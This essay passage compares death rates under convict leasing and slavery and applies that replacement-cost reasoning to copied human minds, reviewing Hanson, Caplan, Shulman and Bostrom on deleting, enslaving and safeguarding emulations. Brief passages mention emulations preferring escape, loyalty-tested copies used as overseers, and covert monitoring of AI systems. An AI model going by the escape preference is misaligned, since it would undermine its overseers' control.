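A convict's death could cost the lessee money, depending on how he paid for the lease. In 1883 Tennessee invited bids of at least 100,000 dollars a year for the labour of all its roughly 1,300 convicts. The minimum bid came to about 75 dollars per convict, roughly half what it had cost to hire a slave for a year in the Upper South. Under a fixed rent, a death left the lessee paying the same amount for fewer workers until the courts sent a replacement. If that took three months and the convict's labour was worth 142 dollars a year, the lessee lost about 35 dollars, whereas a slaveowner in the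 late 1850s would have lost about 1,300 dollars when a slave died.

South Carolina charged lessees for escapes, and by 1881 they owed the state about $25,000. If the state charged nothing for deaths, a lessee would have lost more money when a convict escaped than when he died.

### How many convicts died

Most of the figures below come from *The Convict Lease System in the Southern States* (1883), for which the novelist George Washington Cable collected death rates from official reports. The Alabama figure comes from Brinkley.

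| State | Period | Group | Deaths per hundred a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 1873 | Black leased convicts | 25 |
| North Carolina | 1879–1880 | Railroad gangs | nearly 11.5 |
| Texas | 1879–1880 | Railroad gangs | 4.7 |
| Texas | 1879–1880 | Plantation gangs | 4.9 |
| Texas | 1879–1880 | Ironworks | 5.4 |
| Texas | 1879–1880 | Woodcutting camps | more than 25 |
| Mississippi | 1880–1881 | Gangs outside the prison | more than 8 |
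| Louisiana | 1881 | All state convicts | 14 |
| Virginia | 1880–1881 | Railroad gang, including accidents | 11 |
| Virginia | 1880–1881 | Convicts kept in the state prison | between 1 and 2 |

Prisoners who were not leased out died much less often. P. D. Sims, a Tennessee physician, told the National Prison Congress in 1886 that yearly deaths averaged 15 per thousand in 28 state prisons that did not lease convicts and 64 per thousand in 11 that did. Brinkley reports a larger gap for Alabama, where leased convicts died at about ten times the rate of prisoners in states without leasing.

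The recorded death rates in the camps may be too low. Lessees in North Carolina sent dying men back to the prison, and Cable added 21 such deaths to the railroad's total. Governors also pardoned convicts too sick to work. Of a hundred convicts the governor of Texas pardoned in 1879 and 1880, nearly a quarter were hopelessly diseased, disabled or demented. North Carolina also leased out only able-bodied convicts, who should have died less often than the prisoners left behind.

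Cable's argument that hardly any convict could survive ten years is weaker. He based it on the fact that none of the Mississippi convicts with long sentences had served eleven years by December 1881. But anyone who had served that long must have entered prison by 1870, when the system was still new, and pardons had freed others. The yearly death rates are better evidence. At 8 percent a year, about 43 percent of convicts would survive ten years.

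The closest comparison with slavery comes from North Carolina, where Fisher's hired slaves and the leased convicts both worked for railroads, about twenty years apart. Fewer than 1 percent of the slaves died in 1860, while the convicts died at a rate of nearly 11.5 percent a year in 1879–1880. Fisher may have been lucky or unusually careful. But even if a typical contractor had lost four times as many slaves as he did, the convicts would still have died at almost four times the rate.

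### What else differed from slavery

The slaves and the convicts in North Carolina differed in more than replacement cost. Many of the convicts dug tunnels through the mountains, which was probably more dangerous than most of the work Fisher's people did. Convicts in general often arrived sick from county jails. Their guards chained them, crowded them into stockades and shot people who tried to escape. In Texas, 35 of the 256 convict deaths in 1879 and 1880 were from gunshot wounds. If an employer shot a hired slave he could have recaptured, the slave's owner could have sued him, but a convict had no owner with money at stake.

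The state could have protected convicts, but it often had a financial reason not to. In Alabama, convict leasing supplied 73 percent of state revenue in 1898. Many voters and officials also thought convicts deserved to suffer. Lessees could sublet convicts to people over whom officials had even less control. An old account of a railroad company's lease, reprinted by the Mt. Zion Memorial Fund (2017), puts the usual death rate at 10 percent a year and blames the sub-lessees and guards rather than the main lessee.

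A lessee also couldn't sell a convict, and had no claim to his children or to his labour after the sentence ended. A slaveowner who ruined a worker's health would have lost some resale value, even where replacements were cheap. A lessee lost nothing from an injury if the man could still work until his release.

The Texas figures show that factors other than replacement cost mattered a great deal. Convicts there cost about the same to replace wherever they worked, but the death rate in the woodcutting camps was about five times that on the railroads. Low replacement cost can explain why a lessee would tolerate the deaths in the woodcutting camps, but not why the other camps were so much less deadly. The difference must have come from the work, the places, the managers or which convicts the lessees sent to each camp.

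Making convicts expensive to rent didn't necessarily protect them either. In Georgia, contractors' bids eventually rose to about the level of free workers' wages. A lessee who paid that much would want more work for his money, but if his rent stopped when a convict died, the higher rent would not make the death cost him any more. Replacement cost can therefore be close to zero even when the yearly rent is high. (The same would be true of a yearly licence fee for a copied worker, if another copy could take over the licence.)

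Free workers also cost employers little to replace, but they could leave a deadly camp or demand higher wages to stay, so a railroad with a bad reputation had to pay more for labor. Convicts could only try to escape or make themselves unfit for work, as some in Kentucky did by cutting off their own fingers or hands.

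## What near-zero copying cost does to the owner's calculation

A lessee whose convict died had to wait for the courts to send another, while the owner of an emulation could start a new copy within minutes, and it would already know the job. The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed account of how an economy of such copies might work in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that emulations are cheap to make and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applies standard economics. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes his estimate that, if his key assumptions hold, the analysis will usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations.

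One of those assumptions is that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive. AI has advanced so much since 2016 that this now looks unlikely. If other software could do the same work for less, owners would have little reason to run emulations, so the calculation would matter only for jobs that emulations do best.

### The profit formula for a copy

For an owned emulation, the planter's profit formula becomes:

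Yearly profit = output − running cost − rC − d(C + L)

C is the copying cost, which replaces a captive's price, and r is the interest rate. The annual death risk, d, becomes the average number of times a year that the owner loses a copy and starts another. Each time, the owner also loses L, the value of whatever the copy had learned since the owner last saved it plus the work missed during the restart.

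An emulation's owner pays a running cost instead of a worker's upkeep, and Hanson expects about half of it to be hardware rent and half energy and cooling. The owner pays this for whichever copy is on the hardware, and can run another copy there after deleting one. A planter's investment was in the worker's body, so he lost it when the worker died. The emulation's owner may have paid a great deal to scan and train the original, but that money is spent whatever happens to the copies, so it doesn't affect how hard to work them.

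When C is close to zero, the cost of losing a copy is almost entirely L. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. If a restart takes another five minutes, the owner loses at most ten minutes' work. A Jamaican planter who lost a man worth £50 in the early 1760s lost the equivalent of about five and a half years' hire.

In the planter's example, the hard pace brought in 2 pounds a year more than the normal one. If upkeep was 4 pounds, the worker's total output at the hard pace was 16 pounds. If an emulation had the same output, cost 4 pounds a year to run and never broke down at the normal pace, the hard pace would earn its owner more until breakdowns took up an eighth of the working time. That is about seven breakdowns in a ten-hour day if each takes ten minutes.

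When copying a mind costs almost nothing, the owner has almost no financial reason to preserve a particular copy. They keep raising the pace of work until mistakes and breakdowns cancel the extra output.

The owner can also ignore slow damage. A planter had to consider deaths that overwork might cause years later, but an owner who deletes a copy after eight hours loses nothing from harm that would appear in the ninth. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, mentions that operators could alter an emulation's software to mimic the effects of drugs. A stimulant that raised output for eight hours and then wrecked the mind would be profitable. Employers who leased convicts had a similar reason to ignore lasting harm to them.

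### What neglect no longer saves

Cheap replacement removes a reason to care for workers, but it gives the owner no reason to do harm that lowers output. A planter who cut rations saved money on food, whereas a virtual meal costs almost nothing. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says that even spectacular virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running the brain. An owner would therefore save almost nothing by keeping a copy hungry or in a squalid room. Doing so would be profitable only if suffering made the copy work harder, and Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan disagree about whether it would.

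An emulation also can't catch malaria or arrive from a slave ship with dysentery, so disease wouldn't add to the deaths from overwork.

With no replacement cost to save, the owner would spend on a copy's upkeep only to get more output, but most comforts are so cheap that a tiny gain in output would pay for them. Time off is the exception, because a copy that is asleep or walking in a virtual park uses about as much hardware as one that is working, so an owner could still profit by cutting it.

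### What a night's sleep costs

Suppose running a copy for an hour costs $1 and an hour of its work earns $2. A copy that works 8 hours and rests for 16 earns $16 a day and costs $24, so its owner loses $8. The owner could instead save one copy when it is well rested, start a fresh copy from that file for every shift, and delete it after eight hours.

| Arrangement | Hours run per day | Hours worked | Earnings | Running cost | Profit |
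|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy works 8 hours and rests 16 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 24 | −8 |
| A rested copy runs for one 8-hour shift | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Three such copies run one after another | 24 | 24 | 48 | 24 | 24 |

Hanson makes the same comparison in the io9 interview, where he says a copy that ends after 8 hours of work needs a third of the hardware per hour worked. In the book he puts the saving at a factor of two or three. He also expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours a day, which would make the factor two.

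Higher earnings wouldn't remove the temptation. If an hour of work earned 4, the resting copy would net 8 a day and the single restarted copy 24. The difference would still be 16, the cost of running a copy for the 16 hours it doesn't work.

Competition could make rest unaffordable even for an owner who wanted to allow it. In the example, a resting copy must earn at least 3 an hour to cover its costs, while a restarted one needs only 1. If owners who restarted copies drove the price of an hour's work below 3, anyone who let copies sleep would lose money. At a price close to 1, even restarted copies would earn their owners little, which is why Hanson thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from owning emulations.

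Pausing a copy overnight would cost almost nothing, but a paused mind doesn't recover. Sleep is brain activity, so it happens only while the emulation is running.

Changing a copy's speed doesn't make its rest cheaper either, if running cost is proportional to speed. Suppose an hour at normal speed costs 1, so 16 hours of rest cost 16. At half speed, the copy costs 0.5 an hour but needs 32 hours to get the same rest. At a thousand times normal speed, it costs 1,000 an hour and finishes resting in about 58 seconds. The total is 16 in both cases. Speeding up does shorten the wait. Slate Star Codex suggests running a copy's week-long holiday a thousand times faster, so that it is back at work in about ten minutes, but the owner would still pay for the same amount of computing.

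Hanson thinks the cost of running a copy is probably proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. If he is wrong, and slow hardware is much cheaper per computation, owners could move tired copies onto it to sleep. Rest would then cost less than 16, though restarting a saved copy would still be cheaper.

### Copies that last one shift

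The rest example assumes that a copy works as well in its eighth hour as in its first. Hanson's book, as Slate Star Codex quotes it, estimates that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent for each minute of work and recovers by 1 percent for each minute of rest. By those figures, a copy that worked eight hours without a break would finish at about half its normal output. Using the same prices as before:

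| How the owner deals with tiredness | Profit per hour of running |
|---|---|
| One copy works 8 hours without a break | 0.52 |
| One copy takes a 5-minute break after every 50 minutes | 0.77 |
| A fresh copy starts every hour | 0.94 |
| A fresh copy starts every hour and first reads notes for 5 minutes | 0.78 |

Starting a fresh copy every hour is the most profitable choice, but only if the copy can begin work at once. If each copy needs five minutes to catch up, nearly all the advantage over ordinary breaks disappears. Very short lives would therefore suit self-contained tasks better than long projects.

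Hanson calls such temporary copies "spurs". He expects them to do most of the work, with many doing tasks that take about an hour. Shulman had earlier described a similar method, in which an owner would regularly save an emulation's state, find the moment at which it worked best, and start a copy from that moment for each short task. He thought this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks under an hour, because people spend much of their lives tired, distracted, bored or asleep.

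Deleting a copy destroys what it has learned. Hanson pointed out in a reply to a reader on Econlib that workers in many jobs learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. A copy started from an old file would also know nothing about later customers or tools.

An owner could keep the learning by letting one copy live longer. If the owner saves it after 8 hours of work and 16 of rest, the next day's copies start rested and with one more day of experience. That day makes a loss of 8 instead of a profit of 8, so the learning costs 16. If it raises gross earnings by 0.1 percent, each later shift brings in an extra 0.016, and the owner recovers the 16 after 1,000 shifts. This takes nearly three years with one shift a day, but only a day if 1,000 copies work a shift each.

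This might lead to one copy that lives for years with proper rest and thousands of others that start from it each morning and last until evening. Slate Star Codex describes a scenario where the long-lived copy is on permanent holiday, so that every worker begins the day with happy memories. In the example, that holiday would cost 24 a day, while 1,000 one-shift copies would bring in 8,000. The owner would have a strong reason to look after the long-lived copy, because every copy made from it would share any exhaustion or despair it felt. But nothing that happened to the others during their shifts would carry over to the next day's workers.

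### Closer to slave ships than to American births

An American slave owner who worked a young woman to death also lost the children she would have had. Copying a mind requires only one stored file, and making copies does not degrade the file, so working a copy until it breaks down does not reduce the future supply.

In this respect copying is closer to the slave-ship trade than to American births, but a copy costs far less than any planter paid for an enslaved worker. Copying also has no equivalent of seasoning. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) notes that copies need no upbringing or training and can start work immediately.

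Growing demand from planters raised the price of captives, whereas greater demand for emulations would raise the price of hardware. Shulman describes a market in which people keep making copies until the rising price of computing meets falling wages. Hardware would then be scarce and workers plentiful, so an owner would want to fill every hour of computer time with work, much as a Louisiana planter wanted to keep his steam mill supplied with cane.

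We also couldn't judge how long copies lived from how fast their numbers grew. Hanson's 1994 essay suggests that the emulated population could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for it. The number of running copies could double from 1,000 to 2,000 in a month even if every copy lasted eight hours.

A ban on copying, modelled on the 1807 ban on the slave trade, would have to cover restarts from files that owners already held. Otherwise each owner would still have an endless supply of replacements.

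### When a replacement is still expensive

Long training makes the file valuable, but it usually adds little to the value of each copy. In the io9 interview, Hanson says that an emulation's wage would fall to the cost of its hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two good candidates to compete for the job. If training costs 1 per hour, ten years of round-the-clock training costs 87,600, or about 88 per copy when divided among 1,000 copies. If only one client needs the skill, a single copy has to earn back the whole amount.

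Even when training is expensive, the owner loses it only by losing every saved copy. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes Hanson's view that erasing all copies of a trained emulation "might be a great loss" but that deleting one made a few hours earlier would usually be a small one. Expensive training gives an owner a good reason to keep backups in several places. That expense would protect a running copy only if the owner couldn't save it often, for example if it worked for months on a machine with no outside connection.

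Originals may also be scarce. Hanson expects copies of about 1,000 highly productive people to earn most of the wages. Whoever held the file for one of these people could copy it for almost nothing, but everyone else would have to pay the holder's price. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that sellers might charge well above the cost of copying to recover what they spent on training, as software companies do. Copies of the same person might also agree to limit their numbers. A buyer who got one copy, with no right to save or duplicate it, would face a real replacement cost and so have a financial reason to look after it.

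Theft would weaken that protection. Shulman expects a much stronger temptation to pirate emulations than today's software, because businesses spend much more on labour than on software. Hanson feared that if pirates stole a single copy of someone, millions of copies of that person might end up enslaved in hidden places. A pirate would pay for neither training nor a licence, so no owner could replace copies more cheaply.

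For a lawful user, much would depend on what the licence charged for. The fees in this table are invented, and an hour of work earns 4.

| Licence fee | Daily profit if one copy works 8 hours and rests 16 | Daily profit if a fresh copy works each 8-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 24 |
| 0.5 for each hour a copy runs | −4 | 20 |
| 20 for each restart | 8 | 4 |

A fee for running time makes rest more expensive. If another copy can take over the licence, the fee doesn't make losing a copy more costly, just as high rents for convicts in Georgia didn't make losing a convict more costly.

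A fee for each restart works more like a duty on every captive landed, because it restores a replacement cost. Once the fee passes 16, the owner earns more by letting the copy rest. (The table leaves out the fee for first starting the resting copy.) But the fee would also give the owner a reason to lengthen shifts, since that spreads each fee over more work, and to hide restarts from whoever sold the licence.

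### Is deletion a death?

An owner who has saved a worker in a rested state can delete the running copy at the end of each shift. Doing so frees the hardware and loses a day of memories that had no commercial value to the owner, though the copy being deleted may see it very differently.

Hanson predicts that emulations will regard ending a copy after a short task as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as "death". In 1994 he compared it to being too drunk to remember a party. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes turning off a copy as "in a sense killing a person". The reviewer in Reason objects that every copy would be fully aware and have its own identity, and expects serious conflict over deletion.

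Philosophers disagree about a related case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Those who think the person survives could agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters is the continuation of someone's memories and other psychological connections, rather than identity.

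But the survey supports moving an emulation to another computer more than it supports deleting one after a shift. The person who steps out of the machine remembers everything up to the moment of destruction, but when an owner deletes a copy and restarts the morning's file, nobody remembers the copy's last eight hours. Shulman notes that the survey covered only a person's later selves, not copies that had separated from a common original. The drunken party is a closer comparison, although the drinker, unlike the deleted copy, goes on living after the party.

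An owner could avoid some of the problem by storing the copy's final state so that it could run again someday. An owner who can afford to save the copy's state every five minutes should also be able to afford one more file per shift, at least until the files accumulate. But the owner would have little reason to pay to run the copy again.

The owner could also retire the copy and run it more slowly. This would lower the cost per calendar year, though each hour the copy experienced would cost the same. At one-thousandth of normal speed, a retired copy in the example would cost about 8.8 a year. At 5 percent interest, a fund of 175, or the profit from about 22 shifts, would pay for this forever. At one-millionth of normal speed, the fund would be only about 0.18, but the copy would experience one hour every 114 years. A war or the collapse of the company holding the fund could end its life at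 any time.

Owners might find plenty of people who don't mind deletion. Slate Star Codex points out that some emulations will share Hanson's view and volunteer for short-lived copying. This makes consent easier to obtain but doesn't show that the volunteers are right. Someone who agrees in the morning may feel differently by evening, and Shulman expects emulations that care about their own survival to prefer escape. Every new copy would start from the file saved that morning, so none would know how earlier copies felt at the end.

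Hanson leaves open whether identity fades gradually as copies diverge or breaks at some point. If it fades gradually, a copy deleted after an hour loses very little, and one deleted after twenty years loses most of a life. The owner's formula also includes the experience gained since the last save, but only the part that would earn money. If a copy spent twenty unsaved years working on a product that no longer sells, L would be close to zero.

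## Arguments about how owners would treat replaceable copies

An owner who can replace a worker for almost nothing can enslave and mistreat it at little cost, but he may have no reason to. In 2016 Hanson and his fellow economist Bryan Caplan debated this in a series of blog posts. Both drew on the history of slavery but reached opposite conclusions.

### Caplan's prediction of mass enslavement

Caplan predicts that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves, with little human personality. He expects most people not to see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and they could choose slavery. Leaving morality and law aside, he thinks the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that the owner doesn't know how much they can do. Copying would remove that reason, because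 an owner could make a few dozen copies of someone, threaten their lives and see what they achieved. The owner could then demand as much from every other copy and torture any that fell short.

In an earlier Econlib post, Caplan argues that owners who can't tell laziness from weakness waste workers by punishing them, so they do better to offer some rewards too. For example, an owner who executed everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine-tenths of his slaves. Copies of one person have the same abilities, so if one can meet a quota, the others can too. This would solve the problem Barzel described, in which slaves feigned weakness to get a lower quota.

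Plantation records fit this part of Caplan's argument. Overseers weighed each person's cotton and whipped those who fell short, whereas slaves whose work was harder to judge were more likely to gain their freedom.

But the test works only if later tasks resemble the ones the owner tested, as Peter McCluskey points out in a comment on Caplan's post. For varied work, an owner could give one task in every hundred to 25 copies and compare the results, which would add 24 percent to his running costs. Even then, identical copies might all hold back by the same amount, each expecting the others to do so.

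McCluskey also notes that emulations might run much faster than their owners. If a human checked on them once a day, about three or four years would pass for them between checks. The owner could appoint fast emulations as overseers, but he would then face the same problem as an absentee planter in London, whose managers in Jamaica had interests of their own. Shulman describes a solution that the planter did not have. The owner could test one mind's loyalty exhaustively, staff every post with copies of it, and restart them before experience changed their views.

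### Would slavery pay for complex work?

Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery*, a short review of the economics of slavery. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, which owners have combined in different ways. Under full control, owners directed slaves closely and used pain to enforce orders, as in mining, rowing galleys or picking cotton. Domestic and skilled slaves often had more freedom and could keep some income. In Southern cities, some slaves chose their own work and lodgings and paid their owners a fixed sum or a share of their earnings. Owners could also let slaves buy their freedom.

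Hanson expects most emulations to do complex jobs, where close control works badly because it hurts motivation. For those jobs, he thinks an investor could get most of the benefit of ownership by lending an emulation money and collecting the debt. In the exchange on Econlib, he compares emulations to the few hundred most productive people alive, whom threats of pain do not motivate.

Caplan answers that research on motivation mostly covers workers who can quit. His counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not leave, worked under threat of death and built a bomb quickly. This is weak evidence that terror makes people productive, because Soviet spies had obtained plans of the American bomb and the leading scientists received generous rewards. Caplan also dismisses the low productivity of Soviet labour camps, because he thinks their main purpose was to crush enemies. But Anderson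 and Tollison describe camp managers with output quotas, so the camps are at least some evidence that terror can produce poor work.

American owners could profit even from poorly motivated workers. If free labour cost twice as much as slave labour, as Rönnbäck found, a slave who did just over half as much as a free worker still cost the owner less for the same work. The owner gained the difference between a free worker's wages and the cost of keeping a slave.

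On Hanson's assumptions, copying would drive wages down almost to running costs. A reader's comment on *The Future of Slavery* gives the example of an emulation that earns 0.1 percent more than it costs to run. If watching it costs another 0.1 percent, its owner gains nothing from enslaving it. The owner would lose money if customers were willing to pay slightly more for the work of free emulations, or if slavery carried a small legal risk.

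This assumes that free and enslaved emulations cost the same per hour of work. In the earlier example, an owner who deleted a copy after each shift could charge less than an owner who let the copy sleep. Enslavement would therefore still be profitable if free emulations refused deletion. It would have little advantage over using volunteers who accepted deletion, so much depends on whether enough productive people would volunteer and keep to the agreement.

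Hanson also argues that most people in history were not slaves, even where competition was strong. But the supply of slaves was limited. Hanson himself says most slaves were captives of war, and Caplan agrees in another Econlib post that enslaving most of today's population would take several major wars. In Jamaica, where planters could buy captives from a large ocean trade, slaves were the great majority of the population.

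Hanson concedes in *The Future of Slavery* that if the law allowed slavery, emulated copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole slave sector. The amount of work suited to slavery would then matter far more than the number of people who could be captured. This concession greatly weakens his point about history.

He also has an argument that doesn't depend on history. He expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so in *Caplan Debate Status* he reasons that the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. That would probably protect the first emulations, but not from someone who later buys or steals the file. A dying volunteer might also accept a considerable risk of enslavement.

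### Choosing docile minds

Caplan predicts that emulations would have little personality because he thinks owners would select for docility. On Econlib he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner spends less on frightening them. American owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", men who specialised in beating them into submission. The owner of an emulation could avoid this by copying someone docile.

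Hanson looked for evidence that owners valued docility and found none. Buyers in the American South paid more for men, for people with light skin or craft skills, and for a guarantee that the person was not sick and would not run away. They paid less for older people and for those whose owners had sold them by choice rather than because they had to. In modern personality research, docile people tend to be more agreeable, which employers value, but also more neurotic and less open to experience. Neuroticism lowers productivity, and the effect of openness varies with the job.

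The slave prices are better evidence for Caplan than Hanson allows. A guarantee against running away is partly a guarantee of docility. Buyers who paid less for someone an owner had chosen to sell probably suspected a hidden fault, which could have been defiance. But buyers also paid for skill, so the prices don't support Caplan's claim that owners would breed out personality. An owner would prefer a docile copy that produced 10 percent less than a defiant one only if controlling the defiant one used up more than 10 percent of its output.

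Atlantic traders had little chance to select people by temperament. A planter might reject someone who looked defiant, but he couldn't fill his estate with copies of one obedient man. The record therefore shows that owners paid to avoid resistance, but not how strictly they would select for obedience if they could choose among millions of minds.

### Hanson's reading of slave history

Hanson claims that slave populations usually shrank because high interest rates made raising children a poor investment. He thinks the same short-term outlook often led owners to work slaves to death. He argues that the American South was an exception because interest rates were low, there was a long period of peace, and the import ban gave owners a strong reason to keep their workforces alive.

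Interest affects the cost of raising children, as in the earlier calculation for Jamaica, but it explains overwork less well where owners can always buy replacements.

He gives no interest rates for any period, and the dates don't fit his account well. Births already exceeded deaths in Virginia and Maryland by about 1710, when Britain and its colonies were at war with France, and nearly a century before the import ban. Jamaica lost its legal supply of captives at almost the same time as the United States, but its population began to grow only around 1840. Cheap credit also can't explain the difference within Louisiana, where sugar and cotton planters lived under the same laws and presumably borrowed on similar terms, yet women in the cotton parishes had about a third more surviving children.

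Other parts of Hanson's account fit the record better. He writes that slaves suffered most during and just after capture. By the estimates given earlier, about 14 of every 100 captives shipped from Africa died on the voyage. If a third of the rest died during seasoning, only 57 were left after three years. He also blames distant ownership, because local managers cared mostly about current output. The testimony about overseers on absentee estates in Jamaica supports this.

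Within weeks of their publication, the economic historian Bradley Hansen corrected several of Robin Hanson's statements in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016). Hanson had written that slaves were about 10 percent of the population of the US South, but their share ranged from 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. The error understates how important slavery was in a competitive, commercial economy.

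Hansen also disputes the claim that white men fathered only 1 to 2 percent of slave babies. When African-American interviewers questioned former slaves, as many as 10 percent said their father was white. Even the low figure could mean that many owners fathered children with slaves. A plantation with 30 slaves and 50 births per thousand a year would have about 45 births in thirty years, so 2 percent would be roughly one child per plantation.

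Hansen's remaining corrections concern contracts. Hanson had described indentured servitude as selling oneself into slavery for a limited time, but Hansen knows of no historian who treats the two as equivalent. Hanson had also suggested that failures in the credit market might explain why American owners did not let slaves buy themselves on credit, although he thought it more likely that full control was more productive. Hansen replies that the South had well-developed credit markets for buying slaves. He is right about buyers, but this doesn't show that slaves could borrow. If Bergstrom was right that many freed adults could have repaid their price, Hanson, who expects debt to replace slavery among emulations, needs to explain why it so rarely did in the South.

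### Cruelty that earned the owner nothing

Hanson had thought that slave owners in the South used pain mainly to get more work. He revised this view in a later post, *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, after reading *Advice Among Masters*, a 1980 collection of American slave owners' writings on managing slaves. The collection gave him the impression that most threats enforced rules with little connection to output. Owners told people when to sleep, what to wear, whom to marry, how to wash and which church to attend. The rules varied widely between plantations, and the usual penalty for breaking them was a beating.

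Hanson suggests that owners justified such rules as being for the slaves' own good but were really displaying their dominance. He also blames overseers. Few overseers had a direct share in the profits, and many owners thought a share would tempt overseers to overwork slaves. But owners could still see a good harvest more easily than lasting damage to slaves' health, and a few overseers used their freedom to beat and rape slaves.

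These writings are awkward evidence, because owners who advised their neighbours had reason to present themselves as careful guardians rather than hard drivers. Some of the rules were also plainly useful to owners, since a ban on travel made escape harder and fixed bedtimes kept people fit for work. Hanson treats owners' demand for similar effort from everyone of the same age, sex and health as evidence against the profit motive. But under Barzel's theory, a profit-seeking owner would make the same demand to stop people from feigning weakness. The whippings at the cotton scales were certainly about output. Domination was probably one motive among several, and we can't tell from the collection how large a part it played.

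If owners want to dominate, a forecast based on costs alone will be too optimistic about how emulations would be treated. An owner would make no more money by keeping a copy in misery if misery didn't raise its output (see the previous section), but he might do it anyway if he enjoys it or thinks it proper. A planter who killed a man while punishing him lost a valuable asset, which gave even a cruel owner some reason for restraint. By contrast, if an emulation earns $2 an hour and restarting it takes ten minutes, breaking it would cost its owner about 33 cents.

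Hanson draws a more hopeful conclusion for a competitive future. If detailed control of people's lives is inefficient, firms that use it should lose out to firms that don't, and this could happen quickly where profits are thin. Competition would not restrain someone who ran an emulation for private amusement or a pirate who didn't need to make money from it. Caplan expects humans to be fabulously rich in this economy, so many could afford cruelty as a luxury. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson tries to state Caplan's position and suggests adding a passion for dominance to explain why Caplan expects such docile emulations. People with that passion might force emulations to be extremely docile even if this made the emulations less productive.

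### Shulman and Bostrom on deletion

Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have written about copied minds without relying on the history of slavery. In a 2008 roadmap that Shulman cites, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg describe what it would take to build an emulation and suggest that it might be possible by the middle of this century.

Shulman's 2010 paper predicts that competition will favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members willingly accept deletion for the group's aims. An owner would not need to torture such workers. Shulman doubts that one country could prevent this by law, because an economy that doubled every few weeks could soon overpower its neighbours. Britain's ban on slave imports survived even though Brazil and Cuba kept buying captives for decades, but British tariffs protected colonial sugar from foreign competition until the 1840s,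 and no rival economy was growing nearly that fast.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that an owner could replace a deleted mind with a newer edition that earns more on the same hardware. If the old edition earns $2 an hour and the new one $2.20, keeping the old one for an eight-hour shift costs the owner $1.60 in lost earnings, so its replacement cost is below zero. They expect this to produce enormous numbers of minds that are mature when they start but die very young. Planters faced a similar choice with old people who cost more to feed than they earned, and many kept them anyway, so owners don't always choose the most profitable option.

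Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, reject Caplan's view of consciousness and hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. They also think consent is an unreliable safeguard, because someone could engineer a mind to agree, or one unusually compliant person could copy himself into a vast exploited underclass to meet employers' demand for such workers. This is close to Caplan's prediction, although no owner would have to force anyone.

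### Safeguards and replacement cost

Some of the proposed safeguards could make losing a copy more expensive to its owner, while others would work in different ways.

| Safeguard | Proposed by | Would it raise the owner's replacement cost? |
|---|---|---|
| A bond posted for each new mind | Shulman and Bostrom | Only if deletion forfeits some of the bond |
| A limited number of permits to create minds | Shulman and Bostrom | Only if each replacement needs a new permit |
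| Informed consent before any work | Bostrom and Shulman | No, it lets the worker refuse |
| Inspection of private computers | Bostrom and Shulman | No, but it helps enforce the other rules |
| Stored copies for later compensation | Bostrom and Shulman | Only if the owner pays for each copy |
| Property, contract and tort rights | Windfall Trust | Damages for harm would; the other rights would not |

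Shulman and Bostrom suggest the bonds and permits to stop people from creating more minds than a welfare system can support, not to protect workers from their owners. Whether they would also protect workers depends on the details. Suppose an owner posts a $1,000 bond for each copy and gets it back when he deletes the copy. At 5 percent interest, tying up $1,000 costs him $50 a year whether he runs one copy all year or starts a new one every shift, so the bond would not discourage him from deleting copies. If he lost $20 of the bond with each deletion, he would do better in the earlier example to let the copy sleep than to delete it.

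Likewise, if a replacement copy can take over the old copy's permit, a deletion costs the owner nothing extra. If the owner has to buy a new permit each time, its market price becomes part of the replacement cost. The owner would then be in a position like that of a Jamaican planter after 1807, who had to buy enslaved workers from a neighbour or do without. The Jamaican evidence suggests that such a rule might change owners' behaviour less than its supporters hoped.

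Any of these rules would need to be better enforced than Grenada's slave protection laws were. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that could examine everything on a private computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and forget the rest. They warn that better encryption might still let owners hide some minds. They also suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind veto later changes to it, which could stop an owner from drugging or altering a worker to make it obey.

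Their proposal is to store copies of early AI systems so that society could later compensate them for restrictions it had placed on them for safety. A similar rule for emulations would compensate the emulations themselves, whereas Parliament, when it voted to abolish slavery in 1833, voted to compensate the owners but not the slaves. But a promise that the state would pay later would not make an owner treat emulations better now.

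*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) applies the history of slavery to AI systems more generally. It warns that treating them as objects could revive the legal confusion of Rome and early America, where slaves were both people and property. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues from the imagined case of Emma, a human-like AI whose developers monitor her constantly, usually without her knowledge, and will sell or rent AIs like her for work. According to the paper, even her consent would be worthless if deception and brainwashing had produced it. Shulman's loyalty tests for copies would raise the same objection.

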